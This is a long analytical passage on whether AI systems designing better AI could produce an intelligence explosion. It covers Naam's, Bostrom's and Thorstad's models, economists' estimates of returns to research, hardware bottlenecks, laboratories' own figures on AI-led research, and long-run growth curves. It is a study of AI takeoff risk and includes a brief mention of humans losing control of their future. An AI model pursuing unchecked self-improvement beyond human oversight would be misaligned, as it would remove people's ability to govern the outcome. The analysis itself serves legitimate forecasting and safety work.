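Speed rises much faster than intelligence, however. After ten rounds, a day and a half before the four years are up, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first one but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The hundredfold gain in intelligence is complete after the 49th round, less than a millionth of a second before the four-year limit, when the machines would have to run more than 500 trillion times faster than at the start. If no round can take less than a month, the hundredfold gain takes about seven and a half years and nothing goes to infinity, because the infinity in this example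 depends entirely on speed.

Chalmers accepts that physics would prevent the infinite version. He argues in his reply that machines could still far surpass us through speed and numbers, even if their algorithms hardly improved. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. That would take hundreds of minds running about 160 million times faster than people. But faster thinking would not have built the uranium plants in a second, so such a being's advantage would be greatest in work that is mostly thought.

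### Naam's shrinking gains

Naam thinks gains in machine intelligence would soon shrink, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but they can still simulate only the smallest systems exactly. Even the fastest and crudest approximations take four times as much computing when the problem doubles in size. By analogy, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence.

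Give the whole design team an intelligence of 1, and suppose that it builds a machine with an intelligence of 2. If the work a designer does in one round is proportional to its intelligence I, the best machine it can design has an intelligence of 2√I. The first machine can therefore design one of 2√2, or about 2.83, a gain of 41 per cent. The gain after that is 19 per cent, followed by 9, 4 and 2. Each machine improves on its maker by the square root of the previous factor, so all the gains after the first multiply to

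2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2

Intelligence never passes 4, twice the level of the first machine. If every later generation gained 41 per cent instead, intelligence would grow without limit, multiplying by 32 over ten generations.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. If difficulty instead rises with the power m of intelligence, the later gains multiply to 2^(1/(m − 1)). That is 2 when m is 2, 4 when m is 1.5, and 1,024 when m is 1.1. With m at 1.1, the first hundredfold gain takes only twelve generations. When m is 1, intelligence doubles with every generation. Naam acknowledges that a takeoff is possible if difficulty rises linearly or very nearly linearly. But his value of 2 comes from chemistry, not from any measurement of how hard it is to design minds.

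The ceiling also depends on the assumption that each machine designs its successor from nothing, in one round of fixed length. Real engineers build on the work of their predecessors. If each machine's effort adds to all the effort so far, the ceiling disappears, even if difficulty still rises with the square.

| Generation | Square, each design from nothing | Square, each design builds on the last | Constant gain of 41% |
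|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 45.3 |

In the third column, the percentage gains keep shrinking, but intelligence rises by nearly 2 units a round, without limit. This growth is not an explosion, so Naam's main point holds if difficulty really does rise with the square, but he is wrong that intelligence tops out.

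A new method can also avoid this kind of scaling. Protein folding was one of Naam's hard problems. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. It had learned from known structures instead of simulating the movement of every atom.

### What Intel shows

Naam also cites Intel, whose engineers have for decades used its processors to design better ones without causing runaway improvement. He regards corporations as intelligences far greater than any person and notes that, although they already work to improve themselves, none has achieved transcendence.

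*Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad's critique, cites an economic study of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity kept doubling at a steady pace, but each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the beginning. Better tools helped, but the industry kept up the pace by employing far more researchers.

That figure can support either side. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times, so each doubling needed about 14 per cent more effort than the last. The human workforce could grow about that fast, so the doubling time stayed level. If digital minds had done all the research, and each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled their number, the effort would have doubled each time the task became 14 per cent harder. Progress would then have run away, with each doubling taking only about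 57 per cent as long as the one before.

The calculation overstates the case for a runaway, since digital minds would also have had to build the factories and wait for each batch of chips. But it shows that Intel is a weak test, because the company's feedback loop could not produce its own researchers.

Naam is more persuasive about where such a loop would have to begin. Good compared his machine with any one person, but tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people contribute to the hardware, materials and software behind an advanced computer. A machine slightly cleverer than each of them would not match all of them together, and Naam expects it to get good job offers rather than take over the world. But this argument applies to a single machine. A developer that could run millions of copies at once would have a large organisation from the start.

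### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom split the problem into effort and resistance. As Thorstad sets it out,

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion requires high optimization power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period.

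In Bostrom's best-known calculation, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, I. His figures fit the equation

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

Here I starts at 1, and the 1 in brackets is the constant effort of outside designers, which the system at first equals and then increasingly outstrips. The constant k is such that intelligence would double every 18 months on the outside effort alone. Changing only the recalcitrance gives very different futures:

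| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | just under 18 months | Yes, at 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | No |
| rises as I | 15.5 months | about 2,150 years | No |

These futures reach their first doubling only eight months apart, but they reach a thousandfold gain more than two thousand years apart. A laboratory whose system had doubled in intelligence in about a year would therefore know little about which future it was in.

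Bostrom bases his choice of 1/I on history. He supposes that a roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law combined with better software. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because chip research needed eighteen times more of it. Intelligence also has not kept pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

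Correcting for effort weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad supposes. The effort needed to double capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of capacity. Capacity rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the effort per added unit fell more than 150,000-fold. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, Bostrom's model would still diverge, with a growth exponent of about 1.8 instead of 2. Thorstad's case against the model therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and whether that is true depends on how we measure intelligence.

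Bostrom gave five further reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds none sufficient. Three are plausible improvements: refining the first brain emulation, training a system on a much larger library, and running it on more or faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think the gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations might soon bring diminishing returns. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might complete the software, and that general reasoning ability might become good enough to improve itself. Thorstad says these only restate the hope of an explosion. That seems right, since neither comes with evidence that it is likely.

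### How long could the gains last?

Thorstad objects that believers in an intelligence explosion must claim that growth stays fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries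 run out no matter who does the research.

A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of his paper, replies that progress doesn't have to slow down as problems get harder. If the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty, each doubling of intelligence can take less time than the last even though it requires more work, as in the chip calculation above. So an explosion is possible despite diminishing returns, but only if research effort grows fast enough to offset them, and economists can try to measure whether it does.

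Bottlenecks are a second reason. If nine-tenths of a program's running time falls to zero and the last tenth stays the same, the program becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits are a third reason. Chips overheat, the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These obstacles would certainly slow progress in hardware. They are less decisive against Chalmers's argument, which already counts a shortage of resources as a defeater. A tenfold increase in the pace of research would also be enormous, even if it went no further.

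Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in areas such as chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves. The evidence from chess and Go depends on Elo ratings, whose logarithmic scale makes exponential gains look linear. He invited believers in an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizons, which appeared after his paper, have grown exponentially for several years. But nobody has shown that a system with twice the time horizon is twice as intelligent, or twice as good at designing its successor.

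Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also concerns design ability, not intelligence, and many people cleverer than Turing could not have done what he did. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Turing's machines did not design anything, so the example does not show design ability passing from one generation to the next.

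Commenters on *Summary* also disagreed about how long growth has to last. One reader saw no reason for an explosion to last more than a few days. The reply was that a short burst would be like the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but nothing like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The reader objected that the break comes when people are no longer the cleverest agents and lose control of their future, regardless of how growth continues. The two were using different definitions. A burst that multiplied intelligence by five and then stopped would not meet the definition in the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, but it could still be the most important event in history.

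### Evidence that fits both views

Some sceptics point to the record so far. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years after Good's paper there had been no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement. In experiments designed to produce it, modest gains had levelled off after a cycle or two. Yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

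Neither point is much evidence either way. Good's argument is about machines that are better than people at designing machines. None existed in those sixty years, so believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as the best systems approached the top, whatever was happening to their abilities.

Believers have used history in much the same way. The comment that defends accelerating research also argues that world economic growth has sped up over the very long run, so continued acceleration would not be extraordinary. But that growth came from people and their tools, and even if it kept accelerating, that would not show that each AI system could design a sufficiently better one.

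The economist Hanson thinks that Chalmers's main prediction follows from extrapolating past trends, which makes the special argument about machines designing machines unnecessary. Chalmers answers that those trends are too slow. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years and reach AI+ at best. Hanson also counts cultural and economic growth, which Chalmers considers more powerful, but Chalmers still sees little reason to expect them to open a gap like the one between mice and people within centuries. Even so, as Hanson's view suggests, machines could end up far beyond human level without an explosion of Good's kind.

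### From arrival to explosion, and from explosion to infinity

Human-level digital minds would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. People might create the first ones by emulation and find no easy way to make them smarter. Successive gains might shrink, as they do in Naam's series, or governments might forbid the next step. Even Muehlhauser (2012), a committed advocate of the argument, claims only "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI through an intelligence explosion. The probability depends mainly on the returns to AI research, which cannot be deduced from definitions.

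An intelligence explosion could happen without divergence. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and takes a year to build. Intelligence passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th year, which is "within decades", as Chalmers requires. If each generation took a week, the same rise would take less than a year. In both cases intelligence would be finite at every date, because it can become infinite only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the process of machines designing better machines, whether or not it leads to infinity.

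## Feedback in AI research: the condition for acceleration and current estimates

Economists have measured the returns to research for decades, in industries from farming to chipmaking. To apply their methods to AI, they assume that machines do the research and that the research improves the machines. They then ask whether each improvement speeds up the work by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. Many start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

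dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The power λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The power β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to a continuing rise in the number of researchers.

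Ord shows how the equation changes when AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let H be the computing hardware available for running AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so AI labour is L = HA, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ H^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With H fixed, this is again the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. In the equation, efficiency then reaches infinity at a finite date, although a real process would meet a limit first. Extra hardware speeds up research by increasing k, but it doesn't change p.

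Economists usually estimate a different quantity, the return to research, r = λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The conditions p > 1 and r > 1 are equivalent, since each holds exactly when λ is greater than β. But p and r are different numbers, and papers use the letter r for both. Ord's r is the exponent p = 1 + λ − β, while most estimates of "r" are of the ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. Below, r always means the ratio.

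The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.4, that is 82 per cent as long when λ is 1 and 91 per cent when λ is 0.5. If the first doubling takes a month, all the doublings would take about five and a half months in the first case and ten and a half in the second.

In this model, only the number of AI researchers grows, not their intelligence, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

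### Estimates of the return to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains the condition with a toy example. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so two copies can then run on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, the two copies finish it in 1.5 months. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and all of them fit into eight months.

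As in the earlier calculation about chip research, progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before. The value of r is about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for real software by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in the number of people working in each field. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates. The last two columns are calculated from r, assuming that AI does all the research, hardware stays fixed and no work is duplicated.

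| Field | r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.2 times | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1.5 times | 77% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.6 times | 82% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times | 94% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 119% |

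Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the five. Its estimated r ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so even by this estimate progress could slow down. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for large language models. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecast of a software intelligence explosion used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

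These figures make an r above 1 plausible, but they are weak evidence for it. A count of researchers is a poor measure of effort if their average ability changes as a field grows. The vision estimate also concerns the efficiency of training a system, while the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable system, and that this would also strengthen the feedback.

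Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guess that full automation of AI research might immediately cut this to a month or two, because the hardware that trains a leading system can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon perhaps millions. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, even though each doubling took longer than the last. The initial speedup comes from the size of the new workforce, and r determines whether progress then accelerates or slows.

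### Whether scarce hardware stops the loop

The equation above assumes that research needs only labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 per cent.

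The number of researchers and the amount of hardware have grown together, each roughly tripling every year, so the record doesn't show what a much larger workforce could do with the same chips.

Suppose that doubling both labour and hardware doubles the effective research effort, but that a 1 per cent increase in labour alone raises it by only about a third of 1 per cent. (By one estimate, salaries were about a third of the cost of training leading models.) Doubling AI labour on fixed hardware then raises research effort by 26 per cent, and the feedback is a third as strong. Progress would accelerate only if r was above 3, and of the five fields in the table, only the solving of logical formulas has an r that high.

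The result changes if labour and hardware can replace each other more or less easily than this. If clever researchers can largely make up for missing experiments, the condition moves back towards r > 1 as AI labour grows. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers soon add nothing.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and computing can substitute for each other in AI research. Their basic model suggested that the two are good substitutes. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, suggested that each needs the other. A paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describes the findings as inconclusive.

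Eth and Davidson respond to the hardware objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument works if small experiments are a good guide to large models. If a developer has to test an idea at the full scale of its best system, and uses each gain in efficiency to make that system better, the number of tests it can run stays the same.

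Some evidence suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues show how this dependence could stop the feedback loop. In an extreme case, developers can use better algorithms only if they also have more computing power, so improvement on fixed hardware eventually ends however many AI researchers there are.

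But the pattern has two possible causes. The best ideas may only work in large models, or researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected their models to keep growing. In the second case, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different ideas. Past data can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment could help settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing power. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, hardware is not the main constraint.

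AI could also relieve the shortage by doing research on chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek work out the condition for acceleration when several kinds of research help one another. For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips raises the yearly gain in that field by 0.6 per cent and in the other by 0.5 per cent. Neither field would accelerate by itself, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so they accelerate together. The same method can include growth in the wider economy, which pays for more hardware. These loops are slower than the software loop, since new chips need new factories, which take years to build.

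### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour and computing hardware stopped growing. They multiply three numbers to get what can be called the strength of the loop:

return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability from more efficient algorithms

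Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capability reaches infinity in finite time.)

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the third number is about 6.5. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

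The remaining number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. With a return of 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, and 4.5 points at 15 per cent each compound to roughly a doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

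Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and 0.09 × 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

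That is below the threshold. If the loop kept this strength, each gain would lead to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. Progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as growth in people and hardware alone could sustain, and it would slow down if that growth stopped.

Several of the inputs could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only 4 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.3. Even a correct figure for engineers' own tasks would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs hardware.

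However, one estimate from 2026 has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research inputs still triple, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent a point, and the loop would already be above it, at about 1.2. But combined with the long-run growth in training computation, a tenfold gain implies that the index should rise by about 24 points a year, well above the actual trend of 14 or 15. A threefold gain implies about 16.

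The more serious problem is that 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin soon. The evidence supports the claim that it could begin soon better than the claim that it has probably not begun, because the latest models could be close to the threshold even if the average is well below it.

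Laboratories could narrow the range considerably without giving away trade secrets. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have almost no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems as researchers, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

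### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

A loop above the threshold need not improve everything AI does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop. AI could get better and better at optimising training programs while making ordinary progress at running a construction project, perhaps because the second skill depends on data nobody has collected.

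This division is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would also include much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. It might later spread to other fields. For instance, a system searching for a better benchmark score could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help where data is scarce. Still, a narrow acceleration could begin while AI was well short of human level in most professions, and it might barely affect the economy at first.

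The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $90 million and $10 million, and AI can improve only the more expensive one. Making that process nine times cheaper would cut the total from $100 million to $20 million. No further improvement to that process, however large, could halve the total again. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, the best possible version is only twice as fast.

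Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI is bound to be better at some parts of research than others. An experiment that METR published in July 2026 shows one possible cause. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People were still making progress, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run on one task that people had already optimised heavily, so they may not generalise to newer problems. They do suggest that buying more AI labour is a poor substitute for better AI.

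### A threshold that is not a level of intelligence

People often assume that AI research will start to feed on itself when AI reaches human level. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that no particular level of intelligence marks this point. His model treats the laboratory as a whole, including its people, chips and testing procedures, and calculates a "recursive reproduction number":

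R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose a step forward in AI could make research 6 per cent more productive, but half of the benefit is lost because staff can't check all the AI's ideas. If the same step makes further progress 4 per cent harder, R is 3/4, or 0.75. If the laboratory then improves its testing so that 80 per cent of the benefit survives, R rises to 4.8/4, or 1.2, which is above the threshold even though the AI hasn't changed.

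Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which today's methods have a fixed ceiling. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. He sets the pace so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback.

| Feedback strength, a | When R is above 1 | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 72 years |
| 0.5 | Never | 53 years |
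| 3 | For a period that ends before human level | 12 years |
| 6 | From the start until after human level | 2.7 years |
| 15 | From the start until after superintelligence | 5 months |

Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has measured them, so the results are not forecasts. In the row for a = 3, self-amplification begins and ends before AI reaches human level, but it leaves AI far enough ahead that the later passage takes 12 years instead of 72. The threshold could also come after human level, for example if a new method raised the ceiling and made progress easier again.

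In the model, self-amplification is also distinct from speed. A laboratory with a huge budget can progress quickly while R is below 1, and one with R slightly above 1 may at first look like a laboratory making ordinary progress. The delay between an improvement and its use in research limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, an extra gain can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months, whatever the laboratory spends. Generation time limits growth in the same way in Ord's theorem.

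Sharing discoveries can raise a group of laboratories above the threshold even when each is below it. If a gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, R is 0.7 for each alone but 1.1 for the two together. A regulator that examined each laboratory separately would miss that they exceed the threshold together.

Other researchers tie the threshold to a particular ability. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, start from von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They propose that lasting self-improvement without outside help requires introspection, the ability of a system to form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that present language models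 can do this fully, and note that many systems designed to improve themselves stop progressing after a few rounds or depend on tests written by people.

Their hypothesis concerns a machine working alone, so it doesn't conflict with Burtsev's result. Engineers who understand a system's design can supply the description that the system lacks. A laboratory could therefore pass Burtsev's threshold years before any of its systems could improve themselves without human help.

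### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish more about how much of their research AI does than about how much faster that research has become. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to produce the ratings. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led. Over the same period, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

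The two findings are compatible. If AI fully automated 26 per cent of the work and people still did the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, and a shortage of hardware for experiments would reduce the gain further.

Cunningham and colleagues cite other self-reported figures from Anthropic. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This figure exaggerates the productivity gain if AI writes longer programs or the extra code matters less. A comparison of research decisions is closer to the quantity used in takeoff models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

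In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Such a system helps most with work that someone else has already defined, so the claim does not show that AI has automated the choice of what to study.

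Naam returned to the subject the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He interpreted OpenAI's results on tasks from its real research as flat, despite rapid gains elsewhere. If he is right, AI has been taking over the parts of research that were already easy to speed up, while the parts that hold back progress have barely changed. The steady rise of the Epoch index since 2024 also suggests that no strong acceleration has begun. But neither observation shows that the loop is below the threshold, because in Burtsev's model the first months after crossing it look much like the months before. A better test would be whether each new model raises research productivity by more than the previous one did, but no laboratory has published that comparison.

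## Economic growth, past and with digital minds that can be copied

Inventions helped to produce more inventors long before AI laboratories existed. For most of history, better crops and tools fed more people, and some of those people invented better ones still. Several economists think this loop made world economic growth accelerate for thousands of years. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Digital minds could restore it, because a growing economy could make more of them.

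### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the loop from two assumptions. First, any number of people can use an idea at once, so a population twice as large, and just as inventive per head, improves technology twice as fast. Second, in a poor society, population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence, so technology determines how many people the society can support. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. The growth exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p is then 2, almost exactly the exponent of the 1960 population curve that reached infinity in November 2026.

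Figures from the economic historian DeLong (1998) roughly agree with this for the centuries before 1950. Between 1500 and 1750, world population rose from 425 million to 720 million, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Between 1900 and 1950, the population was about four times as large, and its annual growth rate was about three times as high.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. When Europeans reconnected them after 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This ranking matches their order of size, as the model predicts. But the comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

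### Roodman's date for infinity

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful attempt to fit such a curve. Roodman used estimates of world output, not just population, back to 10,000 BC. Earlier modellers mostly drew a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman let random shocks affect later growth, so a plague could delay an invention by centuries in some runs of his model.

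In Roodman's preferred version of the model, the growth exponent is about 1.55, so each doubling of world output multiplies the growth rate by nearly 1.5. In projections that start from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and there is almost no chance that it stays finite forever. Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman, notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2043.

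The date varies considerably with the data. Other samples put it between 2041 and 2060, and a fit to population alone puts it in 2175. When Roodman ended the preferred series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so adding nineteen more years of data moved the median sixteen years later. With DeLong's output series, also ended in 2000, the date was 2022, which has passed.

For decades, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Most observations since 10,000 BC fall near the middle of the predicted range, but from 1960 onwards each falls lower in the range than the one before. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was higher than predicted.

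Roodman does not expect infinite output, because real inventions and investments take time to spread, people would change how much they save as growth exploded, and the sun and the Earth's interior supply limited usable energy. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest. That seems a fair reading of the exponent, though the year 2047 deserves much less attention.

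### Hanson's three eras

Robin Hanson thinks the same history contains a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by changes in the growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits two million years of world output with three such periods.

| Era | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of output | Doublings of output during the era |
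|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry is late because the transition to it was slow. Farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, but industry and farming complemented each other, so the older pattern of economic growth faded gradually.

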